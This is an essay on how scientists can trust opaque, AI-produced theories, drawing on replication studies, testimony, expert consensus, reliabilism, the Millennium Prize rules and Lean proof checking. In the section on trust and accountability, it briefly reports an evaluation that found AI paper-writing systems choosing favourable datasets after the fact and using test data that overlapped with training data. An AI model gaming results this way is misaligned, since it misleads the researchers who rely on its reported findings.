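In *Why Replication Is Overrated*, the philosopher Uljana Feest (2019) uses the "Mozart effect" to show a limit of copying an experiment. In 1993 Frances Rauscher and two colleagues reported that people did better at spatial reasoning after listening to a Mozart sonata. The piece was by Mozart, but it was also upbeat and in a major key. Playing the same sonata to new listeners might confirm that it has some effect, but could not show which of these features produced it. A conceptual replication would not settle this either, because choosing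 a second piece "of the same kind" already assumes an answer. Feest recommends testing the possible answers one at a time, which she prefers to call exploration.

The same difficulty arises with the superconductor program. If other laboratories confirm that a hundred of its compounds superconduct as predicted, those predictions are certainly correct. But nobody can say whether the predictions depended on the compounds' copper, their layered structure or some property chemists have no word for, so nobody knows which other compounds the successes are evidence about.

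The philosopher Edouard Machery (2020), in *What Is a Replication?*, proposes an account that makes replication less dependent on theory. On this view, experimenters hold some components of an experiment fixed and treat others as random, as if they had drawn them from a larger population. A replication draws the random components again, only to find out whether the original experiment was reliable. Machery concludes that the usual notion of conceptual replication is confused. For the copper oxide, the composition would be fixed, while the batch of powder, the furnace and the technician would be random. A laboratory can draw a new batch without reading the theory, although somebody still has to decide which furnaces belong in the population. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, reply that the account differs little from earlier ones that classify replications by their function,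 and that it allows too few generalisations from replications. Whoever is right, checking the reliability of a measured temperature does not require understanding the theory, and generalising from that temperature to untested materials is harder.

### The experimenters' regress

A laboratory can copy a procedure faithfully and still carry it out badly. The sociologist Harry Collins (2018) argues in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that this can make replication inconclusive. He began studying the search for gravitational waves (ripples in space and time) in 1972, when the physicist Joseph Weber was claiming to have detected them with large metal bars and others were building detectors that found nothing.

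Collins observed that experiments depend on skills that nobody can fully write down. The most reliable sign that a team has done an experiment properly is therefore that it got the right result. But in Weber's case, physicists disagreed about what the right result was. They could not recognise a good detector without knowing whether gravitational waves were there to detect, and they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins calls this circle the experimenters' regress, and he holds that arguments about whose experiments were competent can go on indefinitely.

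The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that scientists have other ways to check an experiment, such as calibration. Weber's critics could send electrical pulses of known strength into a bar and see how well it registered them. In a later comment on his book *Changing Order*, Collins pointed out that this assumes a pulse affects the bar as a gravitational wave would. He thought Weber could have held out longer by rejecting that assumption. Weber did have an idea that could have supported rejecting it. According to an article in Nautilus, he suggested that unstable arrangements frozen into the metal might release extra energy when a wave passed, making the bars more sensitive than physicists supposed.

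Franklin answered that the gravitational-wave case is unusual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* cites another of Collins's cases, the building of a laser, in which Collins acknowledged that it was always clear when the laser was working.

Measuring a superconductor is more like building a laser. The resistance falls to zero, and a laboratory can test its thermometer and wiring on lead, which superconducts below about 7.2 kelvin. The regress can still arise over the quality of the sample, though. If the copper oxide fails to superconduct, the chemists may have made it badly, and an author might insist that a good sample is one that superconducts at 90 kelvin. X-rays would usually provide an independent check by showing whether the atoms are in the right places. They would not help if the theory depended on some feature of the material that nobody knows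 to look for.

Collins's historical argument is that negative results alone did not discredit Weber's claims, and that some scientists also had to persuade the rest which experiments to count as competent. He does not think that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. Since the detection of gravitational waves in September 2015, he writes, physicists have been able to judge experiments to detect them by their outcomes.

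### How often readable findings replicate

An opaque theory's replication record means little without a comparison. The best-known comparison is the Open Science Collaboration's 2015 report on its repeats of 100 psychology studies. *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence* notes that 97 of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, and only 36% of those gave a significant result in the same direction when repeated.

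The other 64% were not necessarily false. *Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology* describes a simple model in which half of the hypotheses psychologists test are true, true effects are of medium size, an experiment has a 50% chance of detecting one, and nobody uses questionable research practices. In this model, 91% of the significant findings are true, but only 58% would be expected to replicate.

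In SCORE's larger and more recent replication study, Tyner and colleagues tested 274 claims from 164 papers, with samples so large that the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. They found a significant result in the same direction for 55.1% of the claims and, after weighting for papers that contributed several claims, for 49.3% of the papers. The median correlation dropped from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications, so the typical effect went from accounting for about 6% of the variation in the data to about 1%. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen definitions of success.

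Experts could read the reasoning behind all of these papers, so readable reasoning does not guarantee that results hold up. But a 49% success rate is too low a standard for an opaque superconductor theory, because data on human behaviour are noisier than measurements of electrical resistance, and the original studies all reported positive findings, which tend to overstate an effect.

SCORE also suggests that readable papers have an advantage that replication rates do not measure, because people can often forecast which findings will replicate. Two teams collected such forecasts, which were right 76% and 78% of the time by the teams' best measures. Three automated methods built for the project did not predict replication consistently. A field can use human forecasts to focus its laboratory time on the doubtful claims. With the superconductor theory, forecasters could judge whether a compound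 looked chemically plausible, but not whether the argument for it was good.

### After a replication fails

When a replication of readable work fails, scientists can argue about which condition made the difference. Otto Loewi showed with frogs' hearts that a nerve acts by releasing a chemical, but later attempts to repeat the experiment, including his own, failed. Nosek and Errington describe how researchers eventually traced the failures to the season. Loewi had first used winter frogs, and the hearts of summer frogs responded much less to the chemical. Other physiologists could understand this explanation and test it by choosing their frogs by season.

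Explaining a failed replication can also narrow the original claim. When other psychologists failed to find the Mozart effect, Rauscher objected that they had measured the wrong sort of spatial ability. According to Feest, this objection forced her to give up her unstated assumption that her original test represented spatial reasoning in general. Her critics could see exactly what she had conceded because everyone understood the terms of the dispute.

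Suppose a laboratory makes the copper oxide and measures a transition at 70 kelvin instead of 90. The author runs an extended version of the program, which also takes details of how each sample was made, and it attributes the shortfall to the size of the crystal grains. This could be a real discovery, as it was with the winter frogs. But any two samples differ in something, so a program with enough inputs can always attribute a failed replication to some difference between them.

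More data do not quickly solve the problem. Suppose three laboratories succeed and three fail, and each has recorded the same 100 yes-or-no conditions, none of them related to the outcome. Any one condition has a 2/64 chance, or about 3%, of perfectly separating the successes from the failures. The chance that at least one of the hundred does so is about 96%. The program could therefore nearly always produce an explanation, and no reader could tell from the theory whether it was sensible.

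Easy excuses also make failed replications weaker evidence. A failed replication counts against a result only to the extent that it is less likely if the result is true than if it is false. In an example by Brian Earp and David Trafimow, described in the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, a researcher's admirer starts out thinking a result is 50 times as likely to be true as false. A failure that is half as likely if the result is true lowers that ratio to 25. Ten failures of varying quality lower it to 0.54, and the admirer now thinks the result is probably false. But if the program has an explanation for almost any failure, a failure is nearly as likely either way. If each failure were 0.95 times as likely when the result is true as when it is false, ten failures would lower the ratio only to about 30.

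Nosek and Errington want researchers to commit in advance to taking every outcome seriously, and an author with a program can do this with unusual precision. Before any measurement, the author can freeze the program and publish the full range of conditions under which it predicts 90 kelvin. If the program then gives grain size as the cause of a failure, that is a new claim, which the laboratory can test by remaking the compound with larger grains and changing nothing else. A sound explanation should pass this test, but one that merely fitted the old data probably will not. Each round takes laboratory time, so it matters how many of the author's explanations have already failed. Nosek and Errington describe research programmes that fail repeatedly and retreat to ever narrower conditions, until their theories commit them to nothing. Outsiders who understand none of the theory can still recognise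 this pattern by counting the failed explanations.

### Running the discovery again

If an AI system produced the theory, researchers can try to repeat the discovery as well as the measurements. They might give the same task to that system again, or to a different one, and see whether it produces the same theory.

Agreement between runs of one system shows that the theory was not an accident of a single run, such as an early wrong turn that looked promising. How much more it shows depends on whether the runs could have gone wrong independently. Suppose a run has a 50% chance of reaching the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. One run that reaches it multiplies the odds in its favour by 5, and three independent runs that reach it multiply them by 125. But runs of the same system share everything it learned in training. If the error lies there, for example in a faulty table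 of measured temperatures, the second and third runs will repeat the first whether or not the theory is true, and the three together multiply the odds by only 5.

Using another company's system helps less than it might seem, because most developers train on much the same scientific literature, and two systems may have learned from the same faulty table. If the theory has already appeared in print, the second system may have been trained on it. Elchanan Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, points out that developers rarely let outsiders search their training data, so nobody else can rule this out. Developers also keep updating their models, and even the team that made a discovery may be unable to run the same system again. Mossel wants anyone who credits a discovery to an AI system to release the training code, the training data, the model and the full record of prompts and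 responses. With these, others could computationally reproduce the discovery as they would any other calculation.

Gusev and Bernal Neira published their prompts and invited others to repeat their experiment with swarms of agents. If other groups also obtain research worth reviewing, that will support the claim that the procedure works, but it will provide little evidence about whether any particular result is correct.

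A second route to a result is more persuasive when it clearly differs from the first, because a flaw in one is unlikely to recur in the other. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude proved a partial result about the Riemann hypothesis, showing that more than 66% of the relevant zeros lie where the hypothesis places them. The previous best was about 42%. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that an independent proof by a different method later gave the same figures. This agreement was reassuring but not necessary, because a computer had already checked Claude's proof.

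It can also be hard to establish that two results are independent. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The day before, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had posted proofs of similar breakdowns in two related systems of equations, after working for about a year with AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after word of their progress reached the company. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his prompts. Until outsiders know which ideas, if any, passed from one group to the other, they cannot treat the two efforts as separate evidence that the approach is sound.

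Researchers cannot tell whether two opaque theories agree by reading them. If a second system produced its own ten-million-symbol theory of superconductors, researchers could compare only the predicted temperatures. Two theories that gave the same temperature for every compound tried so far could still rest on incompatible ideas and predict different temperatures for the next one.

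## Expert consensus and trust in the source

Most scientists who accept a result have neither refereed nor repeated it, but accept it because people they consider competent do. This happens even in mathematics, where anyone with enough training could in principle check a proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can personally verify every result that new work needs, so mathematicians tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. Most members of an ordinary consensus have therefore not followed the reasoning, and when the theory is opaque, none of them has.

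### Believing on testimony

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that it is rational to rely on other people's word in this way and that science could not work without it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People believe far more than they could ever gather the evidence for, and often they could not understand the evidence if they had it.
2. If B has good reasons to think that A has done the inquiry needed to justify a claim, then B has good reasons to believe the claim, even if B cannot follow A's evidence.
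3. Scientists are in B's position towards most of the results they use, including results in their own fields.
4. So much of scientific knowledge rests on testimony. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the community knows it and no single member does.

Hardwig defended the second premise by arguing that if it were irrational to believe anything without having the evidence, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, because each would hold a smaller share of the evidence. He allowed that a layperson may still refuse to defer to an expert who is lying, has a stake in the answer or is giving in to pressure from colleagues.

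For the third premise, he used a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors, which reported 47 events involving short-lived "charmed" particles. William Bugg, one of the authors, told him that the team had spent about 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 on collecting data. One group then spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data. If the other groups worked at the same rate, the three-and-a-half-page paper took about 280 person-years of work. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it.

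Hardwig also held that B's reasons are evidence only that A knows what A is talking about, not evidence for the claim itself. Luca Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, rejects this on probabilistic grounds. If a geologist is right nine times out of ten, her word that a rock is volcanic makes it more likely that the rock is volcanic, and on a common definition anything that makes a claim more likely is evidence for it. Moretti is probably right about the word "evidence", but Hardwig had already answered that B's reasons would still depend on A's, and that most of his conclusions needed only this dependence.

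Hardwig said that a chain of people deferring to one another is sound only if it ends with "someone who possesses the necessary evidence", and this condition causes trouble for opaque theories. The chain behind the charm paper ends with several people, each of whom had part of the evidence. A proof that was merely very long could meet the condition in the same way if a thousand readers divided it among themselves. But the reviewers of the superconductor theory defer to its author, who cannot explain why the theory implies 90 kelvin for a certain compound. A chemist who makes the compound and measures 90 kelvin has evidence for the temperature and can pass it on by testimony like any other measurement, but nobody has the corresponding evidence for the theory.

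### What a novice can go on

When no expert has followed an argument, all the experts are novices about it. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how novices can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming experts themselves. He listed five kinds of evidence they might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. When the theory is opaque, some of these lose most of their value, but others lose none.

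Novices can seldom judge an expert's premises, but Goldman thought they could learn something from watching a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. This works because the opponent knows enough to raise good objections. Nobody can object to a particular step of the superconductor theory, so its author could win every debate about it by default. Reviewers could still object to the author's choice of test compounds and judge the answers. Goldman warned against giving much weight to quick, smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can produce them too.

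Credentials also count for less. A doctorate in superconductivity shows that its holder can judge arguments in the terms physicists use, but the theory does not use those terms. The holder is still well qualified to make the compounds and measure their resistance.

Financial interests are as easy to investigate as ever, because novices can find out who is paying for research without understanding the science. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A company that announces a discovery by its own AI system has a comparable interest in the result. But a disinterested reviewer does not help much if they have not followed the argument either.

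Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. He argued that novices who cannot judge an expert's answer now may be able to check it later. When he was writing, only people with special knowledge could say whether a solar eclipse would occur in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Novices who have seen many such predictions come true can infer that astronomers know something they do not. The superconductor program could earn a record in the same way, since anyone can check a predicted temperature once a laboratory has made the compound. But novices may never be able to check the theory's account of why the compound superconducts.

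### The arithmetic of agreement

Goldman's remaining kind of evidence, the agreement of other experts, is what people usually mean by consensus. Its value depends on how the experts came to agree.

Suppose that five reviewers each judge correctly 70% of the time whether a theory is sound, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or about 31%. The chance that exactly four are right is about 36%, and the chance that all five are is about 17%. The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for each reviewer alone. The Marquis de Condorcet proved a general version of this result in 1785.

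Suppose five experts all ask the same program and report its answer, and the program is right 70% of the time. The experts will always agree, and they will be right 70% of the time. An outsider who sees five votes to nil might think the case very strong, but the five votes count only as one, as do repeated runs of one AI system.

Condorcet's result also implies that a majority does worse than a single reviewer when each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right. If five independent reviewers are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 32% of the time. Accuracy could easily fall this low for an opaque theory if all the reviewers judged it by something misleading, such as how closely it resembled theories they already knew.

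Goldman gives a more general rule. Let H be the claim, X the event that a first expert accepts it, and Y the event that a second does. What the two together do for the odds of H is the product of two ratios:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The second ratio measures what the second expert adds. If this expert is just as likely to agree with the first when H is false as when it is true, the ratio is 1 and the second opinion adds nothing. The extreme example is a guru with slavish followers, where the number of followers doesn't matter. But an expert who agrees with the first only 40% of the time, whether or not H is true, also adds nothing.

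A second expert can push the ratio above 1 by reaching the claim by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or by examining the first expert's reasons and looking for objections the first expert missed. An opaque theory rules out the second method. Experts can still run separate experiments, so a consensus about the superconductor program's predictions could rest on many independent judgements, but a consensus about the theory could not.

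It can still be wise for everyone to rely on one program. If a proof checker is right 99.9% of the time, five reviewers who defer to it will be too, far more often than the independent majority above. But their agreement adds no evidence beyond the program's result. The five physicists who assessed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof all relied on a computer's check of the steps, so their agreement about the steps counts as one judgement. Each of them could judge whether the formal theorem matches OpenAI's claim, so their agreement on that question adds more, though less than five separate judgements would because they worked together. Similarly, the growing number of mathematicians who accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds little to the machine check on which nearly all of them rely.

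### Two human precedents

Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, although hardly anyone has ever mastered the whole proof. A group is, roughly, a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as the primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem classifies them into several infinite families and 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages in hundreds of articles.

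Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work on classifying the finite simple groups, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete. But the part dealing with quasithin groups depended on a long manuscript that Geoffrey Mason never finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a proof of about 1,200 pages. For about twenty years, most mathematicians had believed that a complete proof existed when it did not, although the theorem was true.

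Mathematicians had reasons to trust the classification of finite simple groups that did not depend on checking every page. Specialists had searched hard for further simple groups and found none outside the list, and mathematicians in other areas used the theorem constantly without running into contradictions. The company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version in October 2026. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, but most were minor, so the consensus turned out well. The consensus also met Hardwig's condition, at least after 2004, because for each part of the proof there were people who had worked through it and could explain it to a sceptic. Such knowledge can be lost, and Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began rewriting the whole proof in a series of books partly because the people who understood it were growing old.

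The opposite has happened to Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns sums a + b = c, where a and b are whole numbers with no common factor. Multiplying together the different primes that divide a, b or c gives a number r. Usually r is larger than c, but for 3 + 125 = 128 the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r is 30, and c is about r to the power 1.43. The conjecture says that for any power greater than 1, only finitely many such sums have a c larger than r raised to that power.

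Mochizuki, who works at Kyoto University, released his proof in 2012. It rests on his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which few other mathematicians have learned. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported what they considered a fatal gap. Two years later, Mochizuki's colleagues announced that a journal of which he was chief editor would publish the proof. Peter Woit's *Latest on abc* (2020) called it unheard of for a major journal to publish a proof of an important result while experts publicly maintained that it was flawed. It quotes Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist who had tried hard to verify the proof, as saying that opinion had hardly changed since 2018.

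Expert opinion has hardly changed since then either. According to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, most of the field considers the conjecture open and the theory flawed, and few experts are now willing to discuss it. On 31 March 2026 a group from universities in Japan, the Netherlands and Canada launched Project LANA to examine the theory with a proof checker, according to ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026). By July its members would say only that there might be a gap. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* explains that they were withholding a final decision because the apparent gap might instead come from their own lack of deep understanding.

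LANA's hesitation shows why the dispute has lasted. When a reader objects to an argument in unfamiliar concepts, the author can reply that the reader has not understood it. If agreeing with the author is the only accepted sign of understanding, no critic can qualify as competent. Collins found the same circularity in the search for gravitational waves, where it applied to detectors rather than readers. Breaking the circle requires a test of competence that does not depend on the disputed conclusion, and a proof checker could provide one. Mochizuki's *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) describes formalisation partly as a tool for communication, and his group has begun work on it.

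Until someone finishes, the critics do better on Goldman's criteria. Several number theorists spent years on the proof and could not verify it, and a journal close to its author published it. That is a good reason to treat the conjecture as open, but a much weaker reason to think nothing in the theory is right. It is also a warning about opaque theories generally, because the experts still have not agreed after fourteen years, even though Mochizuki is alive, has answered critics at length and wrote his proof for human readers.

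### Trusting a reliable process

If no person has the evidence, perhaps the process that produced the result can justify believing it. Durán and Formanek apply a version of this idea to computer simulations and call it computational reliabilism. They name four sources of evidence that scientists can use to judge a simulation reliable without checking each of its steps.

Their account starts with verification, which is checking that a program correctly carries out the calculation its designers intended, and validation, which is comparing its results with measurements. The superconductor program can be validated one compound at a time, but it can't be fully verified, because nobody can say which temperature the theory implies or tell whether the program has calculated it correctly.

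Robustness analysis tests whether a result holds when the assumptions change. If the author rebuilt the program ten times, each time leaving out a different tenth of the published measurements, and the prediction stayed within a degree or two of 90 kelvin, it would not depend on a single bad measurement, but it might still depend on an error that all the measurements shared.

The other two sources are the record of successes and failures with similar methods and the knowledge of the experts who build and use the simulation. An expert on climate models knows the equations for how air moves and can recognise an absurd result. An expert on superconductors would also reject a temperature of 5,000 kelvin, but could not use general knowledge to judge whether 90 or 70 was correct.

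Julian Newman thinks that opacity is largely a symptom of bad software engineering, and that well-designed programs consist of modules that people can understand and correct. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides things deliberately. A programmer normally uses a routine without seeing how the hardware carries it out. Newman's advice is still useful for climate models with years of local fixes in them, but it would not help much with a program whose parts have no function that a person could name.

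Simulations usually start from equations that scientists already accept, which helps explain why Durán and Formanek could rely on verification. Durán has since extended the view to machine learning, where there may be no such equations. In the newer version, an algorithm counts as reliable because of how people specified, coded, tested, used and maintained it. Indicators of reliability include formal methods, performance measures and a field's research practices. The view now applies to more systems, but it relies more on their record of success because less theory supports them.

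The main objection to relying on that record is that scientists can build one only on problems whose answers they can check, but they most want to use it on problems whose answers they can't. Suppose the superconductor program has been right about 100 compounds out of 100. If those compounds were a random sample of some larger set, scientists could be about 95% confident that the program is wrong about fewer than 3% of the set. But laboratories test compounds they know how to make, and these probably resemble the ones in the published data the author used to build the theory. The 3% figure does not apply to a compound unlike any that have been tested.

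Random sampling answers part of the objection. If the program recommends 10,000 compounds and each could be made at some expense, a laboratory can choose 100 at random to test. The 3% figure then applies to all 10,000, however the program works and however odd the compounds are. Sampling helps when predictions are expensive to check, but not when no laboratory can test them, as with the temperature at which a material would superconduct at the pressure near the centre of Jupiter.

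A defender of reliabilism can add that people already extend human track records in this way. Mining companies believe a geologist about rocks too deep to drill because she has been right about shallower ones. But they also know that she uses the same methods at both depths, and other geologists can explain why those methods should still work further down. Nobody can say whether the superconductor program handles a compound under extreme pressure the same way it handles the others. A laboratory could test compounds at steadily higher pressures to see whether the program's accuracy falls. If it didn't, that would be some reason to trust a prediction slightly beyond the tested range, but only a weak reason to trust one far beyond it. Reliabilism therefore seems to justify believing an opaque source about problems similar to those it has solved, but often nobody knows how far the similarity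 extends.

### Trust and accountability

Reliability may also be the wrong standard. Inkeri Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the view, shared by most philosophers who follow Hardwig, that scientists must trust one another as well as rely on one another. The distinction goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier. A rope that breaks disappoints the climber who relied on it, but only a person can betray someone's trust. Scientists who cannot check a colleague's work trust the colleague not to fake data or cut corners, and to make acceptable choices between risks, such as missing a real effect and reporting a false one. Only agents who can answer for their conduct can appropriately be trusted in this way.

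On the accepted view of trust in science, as Koskinen reconstructs it, a scientist may rely on an instrument she does not understand as long as a trustworthy person understands how it works and takes responsibility for it. An essentially opaque AI system does not meet these conditions, because nobody understands how it reaches its results and it cannot take responsibility itself. Koskinen concludes only that the accepted view cannot explain why using such systems is acceptable, not that scientists should stop using them.

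The philosopher Jakob Ortmann replies that dependence on AI raises no new problem, because it resembles the dependence on instruments that scientists have long accepted. The history of thermometers gives this reply some support, since people made and calibrated useful ones long before they had a correct theory of heat. They needed somebody who had compared the thermometers with one another and with fixed points such as melting ice, and who could take responsibility for the comparison. Koskinen's requirement that somebody understand the instrument may therefore always have been too strong.

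Uwe Peters, another philosopher, has replied to Koskinen that trust in AI-based science does not require full transparency. One way to develop this reply is to separate responsibility for how a system works from responsibility for how it is used. Whoever wrote the superconductor program cannot explain why it returns 90 kelvin, but can be held responsible for testing it on too few compounds, hiding its failures or recommending it for materials it has not been tested on.

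This reply seems right to me about misuse but less convincing about error, because the program can fail in a case no test covered even if the person who answers for the tests does everything properly.

If the source turns out to be unreliable, nobody has betrayed anyone and nobody is to blame. Nobody is to blame when a thermometer fails either, and scientists manage this by keeping several.

Responsibility for hidden choices between risks is harder to assign. A colleague who sets a threshold decides how many false alarms to tolerate, but a program may have such a preference built in without anyone having chosen it. Users can count how often the superconductor program predicts superconductivity that a laboratory does not find and how often it misses real cases, then decide whether to accept the balance between the two errors. That makes them responsible for the choice, but only for the kinds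 of compound they have counted.

In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Belinda Mo (2026) says that people accept human reasoning, though it is also partly hidden, because unreliable people lose their reputations, institutions can punish misconduct, and colleagues can ask follow-up questions. Mo argues that AI agents lack all three safeguards, since they have no careers to lose and their answers may not reflect how they reached a result. As a substitute, Mo proposes a complete automatic record of what an agent did, with a named person responsible for verifying each contribution.

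Such records do catch some failures. Mo cites an evaluation of two AI systems that write research papers, in which the evaluators found favourable datasets picked after the fact and test data that overlapped with training data. Readers of the finished papers could easily have missed these faults, and the evaluators needed the logs and code to find them. But a log only shows what a system did, and reviewers of an opaque theory need to know why the result follows. Mo's contrast between humans and machines is also a little too sharp. The companies that build AI systems have reputations, and customers and courts can punish them, so somebody usually has a reason to be careful, even if the argument's author does not.

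### How the Clay Institute decides

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its board adopted in September 2018, sets three conditions for a proposed solution: publication in a qualifying outlet, two years of scrutiny and general acceptance. A qualifying outlet is normally a refereed journal of worldwide repute that ensures suitable experts review and verify each paper. Once a solution has met all three conditions, the institute may appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, to examine it in detail.

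To judge general acceptance, the institute may look at the number and quality of independent publications, conferences and awards that discuss or recognise the solution. These are reasonable signs of consensus among people who have read a proof, but they are less informative when everyone accepts the proof because of the same computer check. By Goldman's rule, a hundred conference talks that rely on that check add no evidence that the proof is correct, although they might show that people are starting to understand it.

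The rules allow the institute to relax its conditions on journals if experts it has chosen advise that a published solution is probably correct, but they don't allow it to shorten the two-year wait. Even if a qualifying outlet published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis immediately, nobody could receive the prize before December 2028.

On 4 December 2026, two weeks after Alpöge's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance. It conceded that the rules date from a time when formal verification was far less developed, but maintained that their principles are still valid and concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". It described the path to the "required state of rigorous human understanding" as arduous.

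This goes further than the rules, which require acceptance and never mention understanding. In 2018 the difference hardly mattered, because mathematicians seldom accepted a proof of a famous conjecture unless some of them understood it. It could matter a great deal in 2028, when mathematicians may all accept the proof, use the theorem every day and still be unable to say why it is true. The rules would then allow the institute to award the prize, but its statement suggests that it would wait. Outsiders may not learn how it decided, because the rules leave every such judgement to its sole discretion, entitle nobody to an explanation and normally keep the deliberations confidential for fifty years.

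## Proofs checked by computer

When the Clay Institute adopted its rules in 2018, computer-checked proofs of major theorems were rare and took years to write. A program can now check a proof in a day or less, even if no person has read it in full. How much such a check establishes depends on what the program verifies.

### How Lean checks a proof

A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language. The best known is Lean, which Microsoft began developing in the early 2010s as a tool for verifying software. Mathematicians have since built a large shared library for it, called Mathlib. A complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can be as short as this:

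```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

Everything before `:=` on the third line is the formal statement. The symbol ∃ means "there is", so the statement is that if a is twice some number k and b is twice some number m, then a + b is twice some number n. The last three lines are the proof. The first two extract k and m from the assumptions. The last sets n to k + m, then justifies this by replacing a with 2k and b with 2m and using a library rule for multiplying out brackets.

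Lean handles this in two stages. A large program called the elaborator expands the short instructions into a fully explicit proof, which names every rule and what it applies to. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that proof from scratch. The kernel treats a proof of "if P then Q" as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Whenever a proof uses such a function, the kernel checks that the input is a proof of P. If the author had mistakenly given k + k as the number n, Lean would have rejected the proof, because nothing in the assumptions makes 2k + 2m equal to 2(k + k).

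Because the kernel rechecks everything, nobody has to trust the elaborator or whoever wrote the proof. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describe the kernel as a couple of thousand lines long, and point out that even a language model full of bugs doesn't endanger the result as long as the kernel checks its output.

The kernel also accepts axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. Lean's three standard axioms let mathematicians treat logically equivalent statements as equal, treat equivalent objects as one object, and pick an element from any nonempty collection. An author could cheat by adding the desired theorem as a fourth axiom, or by leaving a gap with the keyword `sorry`, which makes Lean provisionally accept a step without proof. Both tricks are easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on.

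### The part a person must read

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is faithful, meaning the same as the informal claim. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), which uses Lean in system identification (building mathematical models from measured data), warns that a valid proof may establish something other than the intended claim. A person therefore still has to read the statement and every definition it uses.

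In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the example of a two-line Lean version he wrote of Fermat's Last Theorem, which looks right but is false. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's version applies to all of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Nobody could have proved that version, so someone would soon have noticed the mistake. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. The twin prime conjecture, which is still open, is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes differing by 2. Someone might formalise it by writing that, above any number N, there are two different primes p and q with (p − q)² ≤ 4. On paper this is correct. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 5 − 11 is 0, and any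 two different primes above N satisfy the condition if p is the smaller. Lean would accept an easy proof, and an inattentive reader would think that someone had settled the conjecture.

The amount a reader must read to know what a formal proof proves varies widely. When Claude formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026, people wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem, according to Anthropic. The proof came to 13 million lines, but a reader who wants to know what it proves needs only that line and some standard definitions. Buzzard reports that a draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Clay Institute's problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib does not yet define the objects involved.

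### The quarrel over the four-colour theorem

Mathematicians began to argue about proofs that nobody can read long before Lean existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and the computer took about 1,200 hours to show that none of these could occur in such a map.

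The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. Mathematicians had always expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that one person could go through it and grasp it as a whole. Nobody could survey the computer's part of this one. People believed that part because experience had led them to trust the machine and the program, as they would a laboratory instrument. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem meant changing the concept of proof and allowing something like experiment into mathematics.

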